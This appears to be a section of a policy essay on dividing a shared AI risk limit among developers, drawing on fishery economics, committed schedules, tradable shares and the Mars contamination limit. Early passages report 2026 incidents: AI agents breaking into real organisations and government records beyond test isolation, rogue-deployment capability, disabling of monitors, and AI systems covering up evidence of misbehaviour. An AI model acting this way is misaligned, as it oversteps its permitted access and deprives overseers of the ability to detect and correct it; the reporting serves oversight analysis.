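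METR, an outside reviewer, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating for automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, and METR thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It has since reviewed two sections of the August report.

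METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, comes closer to a shared account because it covers four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or protected it against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. These conclusions about abilities and safeguards don't include probabilities, so they can't be used to calculate how much of the shared risk limit each company has used. METR argues that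 repeated assessments of a whole company suit misalignment risk better than a check on each model at release, and tracking each company's use of the limit would also require repeated assessments.

Expert surveys do give probabilities, but for AI as a whole rather than for each developer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey in which researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, within a hundred years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%, so the choice between median and mean matters here too. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent record of prediction) put it at 0.38%. These figures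 could inform a debate about how large the shared limit should be, but they can't show how much of it a single developer, such as OpenAI, used in a given year.

### How long unsafe conduct stayed hidden in 2026

An entry also depends on the developer knowing what its systems did. In 2026, several developers found out late.

Anthropic's models broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to run in isolation. The earliest incident was in April, and the company disclosed the breaches at the end of July. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar pointed out that the company began to review its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. Casar saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. In one incident, the model Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing a software package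 would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation.

OpenAI's agents opened files of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, in June. The company learned of it in August and told the government in September. It was quicker to discover that its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and the company traced it to its agents on 20 July. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in by then.

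The longest gap was in Anthropic's filters that stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The filters did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026. It also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A record of how much risk each developer has used would need a similar way to correct old entries, even for months in which no harm occurred.

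These delays in detecting incidents do not measure how much of any allowance the companies used. A break-in at one organisation is far from a catastrophe, and a developer could use a large part of the limit without any incident. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general cites 80 incidents at OpenAI in a lawsuit. Such counts would not measure use of the limit either, because a developer that searched its records harder would find more incidents and look worse than one that didn't search.

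The delays do affect how current an account could be. The five rivals in the fish war with δ = 0.95 use 20.8% of the remaining allowance a year. If every entry arrived three months late, the published balance would be about 6% higher than the true one. With an eleven-month delay, it would be about 24% higher. Slow detection also weakens any agreement that relies on rivals seeing a breach and responding to it.

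AI systems may be able to interfere with the records that evaluators rely on. A METR staff member played a misbehaving model inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the tester's notes would have caught the attempt almost at once, so METR considers evading monitors this way very hard for current models. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and urged companies to treat the tools that record it as critical to security.

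### Who does the measuring

Companies write their own risk reports, and a company that wants to release a model has an interest in a low estimate. Today a higher estimate mostly embarrasses the company, but under an enforced allowance it would take away the right to build, so companies would be more tempted to underestimate their risk.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access". Anthropic has gone further towards keeping its promise. Reuters's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the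 models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months to test whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's alignment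 tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR studies a single large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Goodfire looks inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. The criticism seems fair for the first phase, because an employee's access isn't limited to short projects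 with a fixed scope.

Short visits also limit what outsiders can check. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, two from METR and one from another nonprofit, had six days on site. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), a Mother Jones article, reports that they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI.

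The evaluators have interests of their own. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, but companies give it computing credit and access, and it can't work without the access. It is funded by commitments of about $71 million, which it raised in six months. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Employees who help evaluators may also worry about their jobs. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI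 disputes.

A shared account would also require evaluators to compare companies, which current arrangements make difficult. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. But Clubic, in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic shuts its METR team off even from METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects, and that it withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may work for competitors. Companies reasonably fear leaks, so an evaluator that covers more of the industry may learn less about each company. A government office with legal powers and duties of secrecy could probably avoid some of this conflict.

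An Illinois law comes closest to requiring developers to measure how much risk they have used. From 1 January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission independent audits and publish summaries. The auditors will check whether developers comply with the law, but a developer could comply fully without anyone knowing how much of the shared risk limit it has used.

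## Fixing each developer's draws in advance

In the fish war, a developer gains little by saving because rivals check what is left each year and use part of what it saved. A government could try to prevent this reaction by making every developer declare all its future draws at the start and holding it to them, however much of the allowance turned out to be left.

### A rule that reacts and a list that does not

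In the Markov equilibrium, a developer follows a rule, such as "use 4.2% of whatever remains". A committed schedule, which economists call an open-loop strategy, is a list of dated amounts. Under a 1% limit with five developers, one list might begin with 1.00 hundredths of a percentage point in 2027, 0.95 in 2028 and 0.90 in 2029. The developer draws these amounts whether its rivals have been careful or reckless.

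Suppose developer A's four rivals have filed such lists, and their draws add up to 80% of the allowance over all time. A then has the other 20% to itself. If A postpones a tiny part ε of one year's draw, all of ε is still there a year later, because no rival's list includes it. A's best list therefore meets the planner's condition, with each draw δ times the one before. The factor 1 − (n − 1)s, which made the rivals in the fish war hurry, no longer appears. With δ = 0.95, A draws 1% of the whole allowance in the first year (5% of its 20%) and 5% less each year after that. The other four reason the same way, so the total follows the planner's path, even though each developer still cares only about its own payoff.

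When each rival instead used 1% of what remained, A's best draw was 4.8% of the allowance, although its rivals' first-year draws were the same as here. Rivals who follow that rule cut back after A overdraws because less remains, and their cuts make up part of the overdraft. Rivals who follow lists do not cut back, so A must make up all of it from its own later draws.

Amir and Nannerup proved the same result for two countries and a fish stock that regrows. Countries bound to schedules take 52.5% of the fish a year in the earlier example, exactly as joint managers would, instead of 69%. The proof requires that the countries affect each other only through the stock. Amir and Nannerup also compare outcomes when the countries know different things as they choose their catches. The outcome is best when they know only the starting stock and the date, and worst when they react to the current stock,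 so more information can make rivals worse off. Countries that remember every past catch can threaten to punish overfishing, so their outcome falls between these two and sometimes matches the best.

Some early models of shared oil fields assumed that firms behave as if they were bound to schedules. In *Common Property Resources, Storage Facilities and Ownership Structures*, Sinn (1984) examined a model by Kemp and Long in which firms extract oil at the efficient speed even though it seeps between neighbouring holdings. He traced this result to each firm's belief that its neighbours will never pump the extra oil that seeps across to them, so it can get the oil back later. If firms instead expect their neighbours to pump and sell that oil, they extract too fast again. Sinn found the first belief unattractive because it means that rivals are not alert enough to profit from free oil. Developers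 are unlikely to hold such a belief about one another unless somebody enforces the lists and so makes it true.

### How long the commitment lasts

A list of draws that binds developers for ever is hard to imagine, so the length of the commitment matters. *Oligopoly Extraction of a Nonrenewable Common Property Resource* (Reinganum and Stokey, 1981) focuses on how the length of commitment affects firms that share a deposit. *Time and Uncertainty in Resource Dilemmas* (Botelho, Dinar and colleagues, 2012) summarises the 1985 version as finding that users who can jointly commit over the whole planning period use the resource efficiently.

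The logarithmic model shows what shorter commitments achieve. Suppose developers file lists for h years and then file new ones for whatever remains. During those years nobody can use what another developer has saved, but anything left at the end becomes common again. Let z = δ^h be the weight of a payoff h years away, and let y be the allowance left at the end. Increasing y by 1% raises every later draw by 1%, and the later years together have the weight z/(1 − δ). For each draw on its list, a developer therefore balances

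$$\frac{\delta^t}{d_t} = \frac{z}{(1-\delta)\,y}.$$

Adding up its draws over the h years gives (1 − z)y/z. The draws of all n developers and the remainder y must together equal the starting allowance x, so

$$\frac{y}{x} = \frac{z}{n-(n-1)z}.$$

For five developers this is z/(5 − 4z). When commitments last one year, z equals δ and the formula gives the fish war result again. The next table uses δ = 0.95. As before, its last column gives each developer's loss as the permanent cut in every draw on the planner's path that would be equally bad for that developer.

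| Length of each commitment | Used in the first year | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years | Loss to each developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For ever (the planner's path) | 5.0% | 60% | 36% | none |
| 50 years | 5.3% | 57% | 32% | 6% |
| 20 years | 7.0% | 44% | 10% | 31% |
| 10 years | 9.6% | 23% | 5% | 54% |
| 5 years | 13.1% | 17% | 3% | 71% |
| 1 year | 20.8% | 10% | 1% | 87% |
| Continuous revision | 22.6% | 8% | 0.6% | 91% |

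Even ten-year commitments leave much of the race in place. At δ = 0.95, about 60% of the weight a developer gives the future falls after the tenth year, when everyone can again draw on whatever it has saved. It therefore plans larger draws in its first list than the planner would allow. The five developers' combined draws fall from 9.6% of the original allowance in the first year to 6.0% in the tenth, then drop to 2.2% when the new lists begin. Developers facing a cut of almost two thirds in one year would press hard to have the limit raised.

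Amir and Nannerup suggest that regulators could collect plans covering a fixed number of years, and they expect the result to stay fairly close to the best path if that number is large enough. In this example, ten years is too few but fifty is enough, and few companies could write a credible plan for AI systems fifty years away.

*Comparing Open-Loop with Markov Equilibria in a Class of Differential Games* shows that rivals who each draw a fixed fraction of the remaining stock follow the same path as committed rivals with a higher discount rate, which gives another way to measure the benefit of commitment. In the example, five developers who revise their draws every year use up the allowance as fast as five committed developers with a discount factor of 0.79 would. Someone who saw only the total draws could not tell whether the developers were impatient or just free to revise their plans.

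### Who gets how much

Any division of the allowance is an equilibrium, not only equal fifths, and in each one the total is spread over the years as the planner would spread it. If the others' lists add up to 60% of the allowance, A's best list takes 40%, and if they add up to 95%, it takes 5%. Amir and Nannerup choose the equal division because their two countries are identical. Five real developers who file at the same time might each claim a third and hope that the others back down, and the lists would then exceed the limit. Amir and Nannerup see an advantage in sparing regulators the long negotiations that quotas need, but the bargaining seems more likely to move to the months before the filing.

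Even if the developers' planned draws add up to the shared limit, they may not form an equilibrium, in which no developer could gain by changing only its own plan. Bolle's *On the Oligopolistic Extraction of Non-renewable Common-Pool Resources* (1986) derives a condition that any equilibrium in a simple model of a shared deposit must meet. According to the paper, this condition has severe consequences for claims that equilibria exist made in three earlier works, including those of Kemp and Long and of Reinganum and Stokey.

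Such an equilibrium can fail if one developer empties the allowance before its rivals reach the later entries on their lists. Suppose payoffs equal the square root of the draw, so that a developer can tolerate a year without a draw. On the planner's path, each of the five developers uses 20% of the allowance over all time. If the other four stick to their lists, A does better by drawing fast enough to exhaust the allowance in ten years. It then gets 49% of the allowance, and its discounted payoff is 25% higher even though it draws nothing afterwards. The others can draw nothing from the eleventh year on, whatever their lists contain.

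With logarithmic payoffs, no developer gains from this raid, because a year without a draw is infinitely bad for it. The fish war result therefore depends on an assumption that fits companies badly. A regulator could prevent the raid by setting aside the amounts that each developer has listed for later years. The schedule would then differ little from giving each developer a fixed share of the limit and dates for using it.

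### Reopening the lists

Some plans later become unattractive to the party that announced them. Long (2010), in *Dynamic Games in the Economics of Natural Resources*, gives the example of a country that imports oil and announces a rising tariff to force down the price that producers receive. Eventually the tariff makes oil too expensive for the country's consumers, while the rest of the world still buys it cheaply. The country would then gain by cutting the tariff, and producers who foresee this will not believe the original announcement.

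Schedules in the fish war do not have this flaw. Amir and Nannerup show that if the countries follow their schedules and then choose new ones at any later date, the equal division gives the same catches as before. Developers that have all kept to their lists would likewise gain nothing by filing new ones, as long as the new lists were also permanent. If they expect to file again every ten years, they will draw the amounts in the table's ten-year row.

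New information about risk is a better reason to reopen a list. Without surprises, a decision-maker loses nothing by fixing every decision in advance, but Amir and Nannerup note that this is no longer true once chance affects the stock. Suppose five developers follow the planner's path and discover after five years that every system carried twice the risk they had recorded. They have then used 45% of the allowance, not the 23% in their accounts. If they kept to their lists, they would reach the limit after 13.5 years and eventually use twice the amount society had accepted.

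A regulator could respond by cutting every later entry on every list by the same 65%, which would bring the total back to the limit. This need not restart the race, because developers have no reason to overdraw as long as the cut depends only on evidence about risk and not on how much a rival has drawn. In practice the two are hard to separate because estimates of each draw are so uncertain. A developer that had overdrawn would prefer to blame the shortfall on new evidence about risk, because its rivals' draws would then be cut too.

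An uncertain limit also makes it more tempting to break a cautious schedule. Botelho and colleagues tested groups of six people who requested tokens from a common pool over at most ten rounds. In one version, the pool's size was drawn each round from a range of 150 to 850 tokens, after everyone had made their requests. If the requests exceeded the pool, nobody earned anything in that round and the game ended.

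If members of a group committed in advance to request 25 tokens each round, their total would never exceed the pool's minimum size, and each member would be certain to earn 250. For rivals who decide again each round, the model predicts first-round requests of about 117 tokens each. Requests that large end the game in that round 79% of the time, and each rival can expect to earn about 31 tokens. The participants could not commit in advance, and they often asked for so much that the game ended immediately. Groups lasted longer when they knew more about the size of the pool.

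However, the cautious schedule would not have held without enforcement. When nobody knows where the limit lies, a schedule has to withstand cheating by even one participant. By the same equations, a participant who was sure the others would ask for 25 in every round could ask for 25 in the first nine rounds and 362 in the last. They would have a 48% chance of earning nothing in the last round, but their expected total would rise from 250 to about 413.

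### Developers that also compete for customers

Amir and Nannerup state the main limit of their result themselves: schedules lead to the planner's path only if the parties do not also affect each other through a market. A two-year example shows why. Two developers each have a fixed amount M to divide between the years, with equal weight on both. Without competition each maximises log d₁ + log d₂ and uses half of M in each year. Now suppose that a developer that draws more than its rival in the first year wins some of the rival's customers, and that this is worth half of log d₁ minus the same term for the rival. Each then maximises

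$$1.5\,\log d_1 + \log d_2,$$

and uses 60% of M in the first year. Since both do so, neither wins any customers, and they have only brought risk forward. A planner would ignore the customers who change sides and keep to 50%.

*The common property aquifer as a differential game* (Negri, 1989) similarly found, in a model of groundwater, that farmers still pump too much when they commit to pumping rates. They stop competing to capture the water before their neighbours do, but each still ignores that his pumping makes it more expensive for everybody to raise water. AI developers who committed to their draws would likewise still ignore any harm those draws do to rivals in the same year, such as public anger at the whole industry after an accident.

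In the 2006 version of their paper, Amir and Nannerup suggest that schedules may still reduce overuse in such settings without ending it. They know of no general result, and in some games players who commit do worse than those who react. AI companies sell competing products, so the table of commitment lengths is an optimistic estimate of what schedules could achieve for them.

### Binding schedules as a form of regulation

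Amir and Nannerup propose that a regulator require users to submit their plans independently and at the same time, and penalise later departures. They contrast this with quotas, which member states of the European Union and the oil cartel OPEC have repeatedly exceeded. A country that expects others to keep to their quotas often gains by exceeding its own. They argue that under their scheme the regulator need only watch for several users breaking their plans together, because a user gains nothing by departing from its plan while its rivals follow theirs. The argument is theoretical, and they give no example of a fishery that has tried the scheme.

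Light supervision would not be enough for AI. In a fishery, much of the deterrent is built in, because a country that takes too many fish this year finds fewer next year while its rivals go on fishing as planned. A developer that exceeds its risk allowance is penalized only if somebody detects the excess and deducts it from the developer's later allowances.

Unlike schedules, the company policies and calls for pacing described earlier are rules that respond to events. A developer can respond to better safety research without causing a race, but it does cause one if it draws more whenever a rival has left more of the shared limit unused. A schedule for AI would have to list things that an outsider can date and count, such as large training runs, releases and the publication of model weights.

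Companies would probably object that such a list reveals their product plans. In the basic model a regulator could keep each list secret, because a developer needs to know only how much of the allowance the others have claimed in total.

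## Dividing the allowance into shares

A share fixes how much risk a developer may take but, unlike a committed schedule, lets the developer decide when to take it. A regulator would open an account for each developer, put part of the allowance into it, and bar everyone else from drawing on it.

### Why separate accounts end the race

Suppose developer A has its own account and saves part of this year's draw. Its rivals cannot draw on the account, so everything A saves is still there next year, as it is when rivals are bound to lists. A's draws therefore meet the planner's condition, and each year A uses the fraction 1 − δ of what remains in its account, which is 5% at δ = 0.95. If five developers each use 5% of their own accounts, together they use 5% of the whole allowance, however unequal the accounts are.

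Schedules reach the same path only if they bind developers permanently. A developer with its own account can change its plans at any time, because its rivals can't use what it saves. Accounts also prevent one developer from using up the allowance before the others reach the later entries on their schedules. And they work for the payoff curves that make rivalry worst. When η is 0.8, five rivals drawing continuously on a common allowance never settle at a stable rate, but five developers with separate accounts each use 6.3% of their account a year, the same rate the planner would choose.

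Separate shares also remove a reason to overinvest. Harstad and Liski (2013), in *Games and Resources*, show that users of a common pool usually invest too much in extraction equipment and too little in substitutes. Others expect a user with a large visible capacity to take more later, so they take less. A developer might overbuild data centres for the same reason. It has no such motive if its rivals' use of the allowance depends only on their own shares.

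### What trading adds when developers differ

The five unequal developers considered earlier had discount factors from 0.80 to 0.99, and as rivals they used 31.3% of the remaining allowance each year. If each owns a fifth of the allowance instead, together they use 7.8% in the first year. After ten years 54% is left, compared with 2% when they are rivals. But the impatient developer A still uses 20% of its remaining share every year. Equal shares may also be a poor division if some developers can do far more with a unit of risk than others.

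Trading deals with the second problem. Suppose A earns 3 log d billion dollars from a draw of d hundredths of a percentage point, B earns log d billion, and each owns 20 hundredths. At a price of $100 million per hundredth, A buys 10 from B. A pays $1 billion for draws that raise its earnings by $1.22 billion, and B receives $1 billion for draws that would have earned it $0.69 billion. Both are better off, and their combined draw is still 40 hundredths.

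Trading also changes the timing. If owners can keep unused permits, the price has to rise at the rate of interest. If it rose more slowly, owners would sell at once and invest the money, and if it rose faster, they would hold on to everything. A developer draws until its extra profit, k/d, equals the price, so its draws shrink as the price rises. With interest at 5%, every developer's draws fall by 4.8% a year, and the five together use 4.8% of the allowance in the first year. Even A, which may still spend its money early, has no reason to use the allowance early, because it can sell permits and spend the proceeds. A company close to bankruptcy, which would use up a common allowance quickly, would also do better to sell its permits.

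Over a longer period, ownership of the shares changes. *Economic Growth and Property Rights on Natural Resources* (Borissov and Pakhnin, 2016) models an economy with an exhaustible resource that people can trade like any other asset. People in the model have logarithmic payoffs and differ in patience. In the long run, only the most patient still earn income from the resource, and their discount factor sets the speed of extraction. The stock therefore lasts longer, but inequality is greater. In AI, the permits would probably end up with the companies and states most able to wait.

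That concentration creates a new problem. Harstad and Liski find that privatisation solves the common-pool problem, but that a few large owners sell too little in order to raise the price, and hold back stocks to discourage competitors from producing later. Use then becomes slower than a planner would choose. The public might welcome slower use if it counted only the risk, but less so if one developer held most of the permits and refused to sell in order to keep newcomers out of the market.

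### When an owner may lose its account

This assumes that the owner can rely on keeping its account. Suppose that each year there is a chance h that A loses its account, because a new government cancels it or the state abandons the limit, making permits worthless. A unit that A saves is then available next year only with probability 1 − h. If A's earnings after the loss do not depend on how much it had saved, this danger, like the chance of going out of business, lowers A's discount factor. The factor falls from δ to δ(1 − h), so A uses the fraction 1 − δ(1 − h) of its account each year. With δ = 0.95 and h = 10%, that is 14.5%, almost three times the 5% that a secure owner uses. In the next table, a cancelled account passes to a new owner who faces the same danger.

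| Chance of losing the account, per year | Part of the account used each year | Years until half is gone | Left after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 13.5 | 60% |
| 2% | 6.9% | 9.7 | 49% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 6.8 | 36% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 4.4 | 21% |
| 16.7% | 20.8% | 3.0 | 10% |

The last row matches the race between five developers exactly because 16.7% is the share of A's savings that its four rivals take in the fish war. A pool shared by five discourages saving as much as a private account that its owner has a one-in-six chance of losing each year. Borissov and Pakhnin similarly argue that everybody in a society becomes more impatient when its economic order is more likely to break down.

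A partial cut does less damage than a cancellation. If A expects the regulator to eventually halve all accounts because the risks have turned out to be larger, then with logarithmic payoffs it uses its account no faster. A will lose half of what it saves, but each remaining unit will be worth twice as much to it because units will be scarcer. (If η is below 1, A uses its account somewhat faster, and if η is above 1, more slowly.) A regulator can therefore scale down accounts, as it can schedules, without restarting the race.

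The regulator cannot safely divide the remainder afresh. Suppose that every January it pools whatever is left in the five accounts and splits it equally again. A then gets back only a fifth of anything it saved, and its best reply leads back to the fish war, with the developers using 20.8% a year as if they had no shares. A new division every ten years gives the same result as ten-year schedules. Redistribution of this kind takes from developers who saved, though it may well look fair because it helps those who have run out.

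### What happened when fisheries divided the catch

Fisheries offer by far the most evidence on shares, and the halibut fishery off Alaska shows how a total limit differs from one divided into shares. Regulators set a total annual catch and closed the season once the boats had landed it. Nobody owned any part of the total, so crews raced to catch fish before the closure. As a result, the season on the main grounds shrank from several months in the early 1970s to two or three 24-hour openings a year by the early 1990s. Crews worked without sleep and went out in bad weather, because missing one day could mean missing half the year's fishing. They cut loose gear they had no time to haul in. The boats landed so much at once that processors had to freeze most of it.

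In 1995 the US government gave halibut vessel owners individual quotas, each a fixed percentage of every year's total. Owners could sell their quotas within certain restrictions. The season lengthened to about eight months in the first year, and the number of boats landing halibut fell from roughly 3,400 in 1994 to about 2,000 in 1995. Off British Columbia, where Canada introduced halibut quotas in 1991, the season went from six days to more than 200. Before-and-after comparisons can't rule out every other cause, but it is hard to think of another that would have lengthened both seasons from days to months just as the quotas began.

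The old system had largely kept the catch near its limit, but it could not keep crews from using up the limit as fast as they could. A risk allowance that anyone may use until it is gone would encourage the same behaviour. The new system gave quotas to vessel owners and not to crew, many of whom lost their jobs, and anyone who wanted to enter the fishery later had to buy quota from those who had received it free.

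Halibut quotas are renewed every year, though, while a developer's share of the risk allowance is never renewed. Alaska's quotas ended the race within a season, but that doesn't show whether owners also look after a stock over decades. The best-known study of that question is *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* by Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008). It used catch records from 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003, and counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its previous maximum. By 2003, 121 of the fisheries had tradable individual quotas. About 27% of the others had collapsed, roughly twice the proportion among those with quotas. The study estimated that if every fishery had adopted quotas in 1970, only 9% would have collapsed by 2003.

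Critics doubt that quotas deserve all the credit. Countries that adopt them, such as New Zealand and Iceland, tend to have good fisheries science and effective enforcement anyway. Costello and his colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing similar fisheries, but they could match them only on recorded characteristics. A small catch also does not prove that the stock is small, since a government may have cut the catch to let the fish recover. Studies that measured fish stocks directly found smaller benefits. Chu (2009) examined 20 stocks under individual quotas and found that 12 grew after the change and 8 kept declining. Essington (2010) compared North American fisheries with and without shares and found that shares made catches and stocks steadier from year to year but did not raise the average stock.

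The hardest objection to answer is that some of the gain Costello and his colleagues measured probably came from the total limit rather than the quotas. A quota is a percentage of a total limit, so a fishery can't have quotas without one, and many of the fisheries without quotas had no effective limit. AI has no total limit yet, so one would have to be set before it could be divided into shares.

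Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) avoided part of this problem in *Catch Shares Slow the Race to Fish* by asking a narrower question. They paired each of 39 US fisheries that had introduced shares with a similar fishery that had not, and compared how landings were spread over the year before and after the change. Landings became more evenly spread in the fisheries with shares than in the matched fisheries, both when they pooled the data and when they estimated each pair separately and combined the results. This is good evidence that the Alaskan experience was not a special case. However, the study measured timing within a year, not the health of the fish, and an average over 39 fisheries does not show that every one of them slowed down.

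Pairing can mislead because boats that leave one fishery may move to another. Cunningham, Bennear and Smith (2016) found signs of this after New England introduced shares for cod and other groundfish, when some boats increased their catches further south. If a control fishery receives such boats, the comparison exaggerates the effect of shares. Similarly, an AI developer short of permits might move its riskiest work to a country outside the scheme, or into activities that the accounts do not cover.

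### The limit on contaminating Mars

Rival spacefaring nations have divided a limit on risk among themselves once before. When they began to send probes to other planets, scientists feared that microbes from Earth would spread there and ruin the search for native life. In 1966 a subcommittee of the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, recommended keeping the chance of contaminating a planet of biological interest below 1 in 1,000 over the whole period of biological exploration. COSPAR adopted the limit in 1969 for a period ending in 1988 (Tennen 2002, *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy*).

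COSPAR's limit was a fixed total of risk that competitors shared and could not replenish, which makes it a closer precedent than any fishery. COSPAR divided the total by nation. If it is 100 chances in 100,000, the United States received 44, the Soviet Union 44 and all other nations together 12, according to NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015).

Each nation then divided its share among its own missions. In the United States, NASA's planetary quarantine officer did this, taking account of the type of each mission and how many similar ones were likely to follow. Hall's *Planetary Quarantine* lists an allocation of 4.5 chances in 100,000 for the probe Mariner 4 and 10 in 100,000 for each of the two Viking launches, which carried landers. The officer had raised the Viking figure from 7.2 after earlier Mariner missions to Mars succeeded, so the two launches together could use 20 of the 44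 chances in 100,000 allotted to the United States.

That increase raises the question of whether an AI developer should get its draw back after a period without a catastrophe. A refund is justified only if new evidence shows that the risk was smaller than the officer had assumed. It is natural to give a probe's unused part of the limit to the next mission once the probe has safely flown past Mars and can no longer contaminate it, but the chance of an accident existed on the day of launch. If a developer got its draw back after every year without a catastrophe, it could go on taking risks forever without exceeding the limit, as it could under a limit that resets each year.

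Engineers divided the mission allocations further. *The Voyager Planetary Quarantine Model* (Chamberlain, 1967) describes a plan for a 1973 Mars mission that split the mission's limit among the launch vehicle and two planetary vehicles, and then among every route to Mars the engineers could think of, including rocket exhaust, loose particles and broken pieces of the spacecraft. Chamberlain conceded that the chance of having overlooked an important route might be larger than the tiny amount reserved for unforeseen ones. He wrote that the model could not prove that a mission met its limit, but he did not see this as a reason not to try.

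Adding up the risks was also doubtful. The standard formula multiplied the expected number of microbes released by the chance that any single one would grow and spread. Harrison and North (1973) objected in *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models* that this treats each microbe's fate as independent of the others. Suppose instead that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all the microbes could grow and spread on Mars, and that otherwise they would all die. A thousand microbes would then pose the same 1 in 10,000 risk as one, but the formula gives 1 in 10. Under this extreme assumption, American and Soviet risks would also overlap almost completely, so the two shares would not add up to the total.

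Rivals could not check each other's shares. The Soviet Union said it had thoroughly sterilised the landing capsule of its Venus 3 probe, but never said how. According to NASA's history, American scientists believed the unsterilised main part of the craft had crashed into Venus in 1966, and some thought another Soviet probe, Zond 2, had probably hit Mars. If so, Soviet craft had already released considerably more microbes there than COSPAR had expected from all robotic exploration. At a COSPAR meeting in Prague, Richard Porter of the US National Academy of Sciences warned that American policy might need review.

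*Planetary Contamination II*, a paper on Soviet and American practices, argued that the United States would greatly increase the cost and complexity of its programme without significantly reducing the chance of actual contamination, and that one country's policy must reflect what the others do. In *Contamination of Mars*, Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg responded to this argument and to another, that microbes were extremely unlikely to escape from a spacecraft or to multiply on Mars. Proponents of each argument had used it to call for abandoning COSPAR's standards. A version of the first argument applies to AI. Private accounts protect a developer's savings from its rivals, but they don't protect the developer from a catastrophe that a rival causes by overdrawing.

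However, the system ended because the numbers were too uncertain, not because of cheating. The calculations depended on the chance that a microbe from Earth would grow on Mars. The National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) records that published estimates of that chance varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978. In 1970 an American panel recommended a figure of 1 in 10,000. In 1978, after the Viking landers had examined the planet, a panel reluctantly chose a figure below 1 in 10 billion for the surface outside the polar regions. A Viking lander would have used its whole allocation by releasing a single living microbe under the 1970 figure, but could have released a million under the 1978 figure.

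In 1982 NASA proposed to drop the calculations, and in 1984 COSPAR replaced the shared limit with categories based on the target and the type of mission. Landers without instruments to look for life, for example, can now carry at most about 300,000 bacterial spores, the level on the Viking landers before their final sterilisation. Technicians can check that limit by counting spores, but nobody could check a probability of 1 in 10,000. In 1992 the National Research Council endorsed the change, describing the potential for contamination as "difficult, if not impossible" to estimate.

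Tennen adds that the original requirements were scientific self-regulation without the force of law. Two hostile superpowers still accepted a division of risk on paper, which suggests that agreeing on shares need not be the hardest step. Giving the shares practical effect was harder. Today's AI safety policies, which attach required safeguards to levels of capability, resemble the categories that replaced the Martian limit more than the limit itself.

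### Tradable permits for AI

Recent proposals for permits in AI divide up computing power, which is easier to count than risk. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses "Plan A", a proposal by Larsen and colleagues. Countries would cap their total production of computing hardware and robots and auction freely tradable permits. The state would pay out the revenue to everybody as a "Citizen's Dividend". The paper describes this as equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income. Ownership of the hardware would remain concentrated, but the payment would be harder to evade than a tax because companies would have to buy permits before they built anything.

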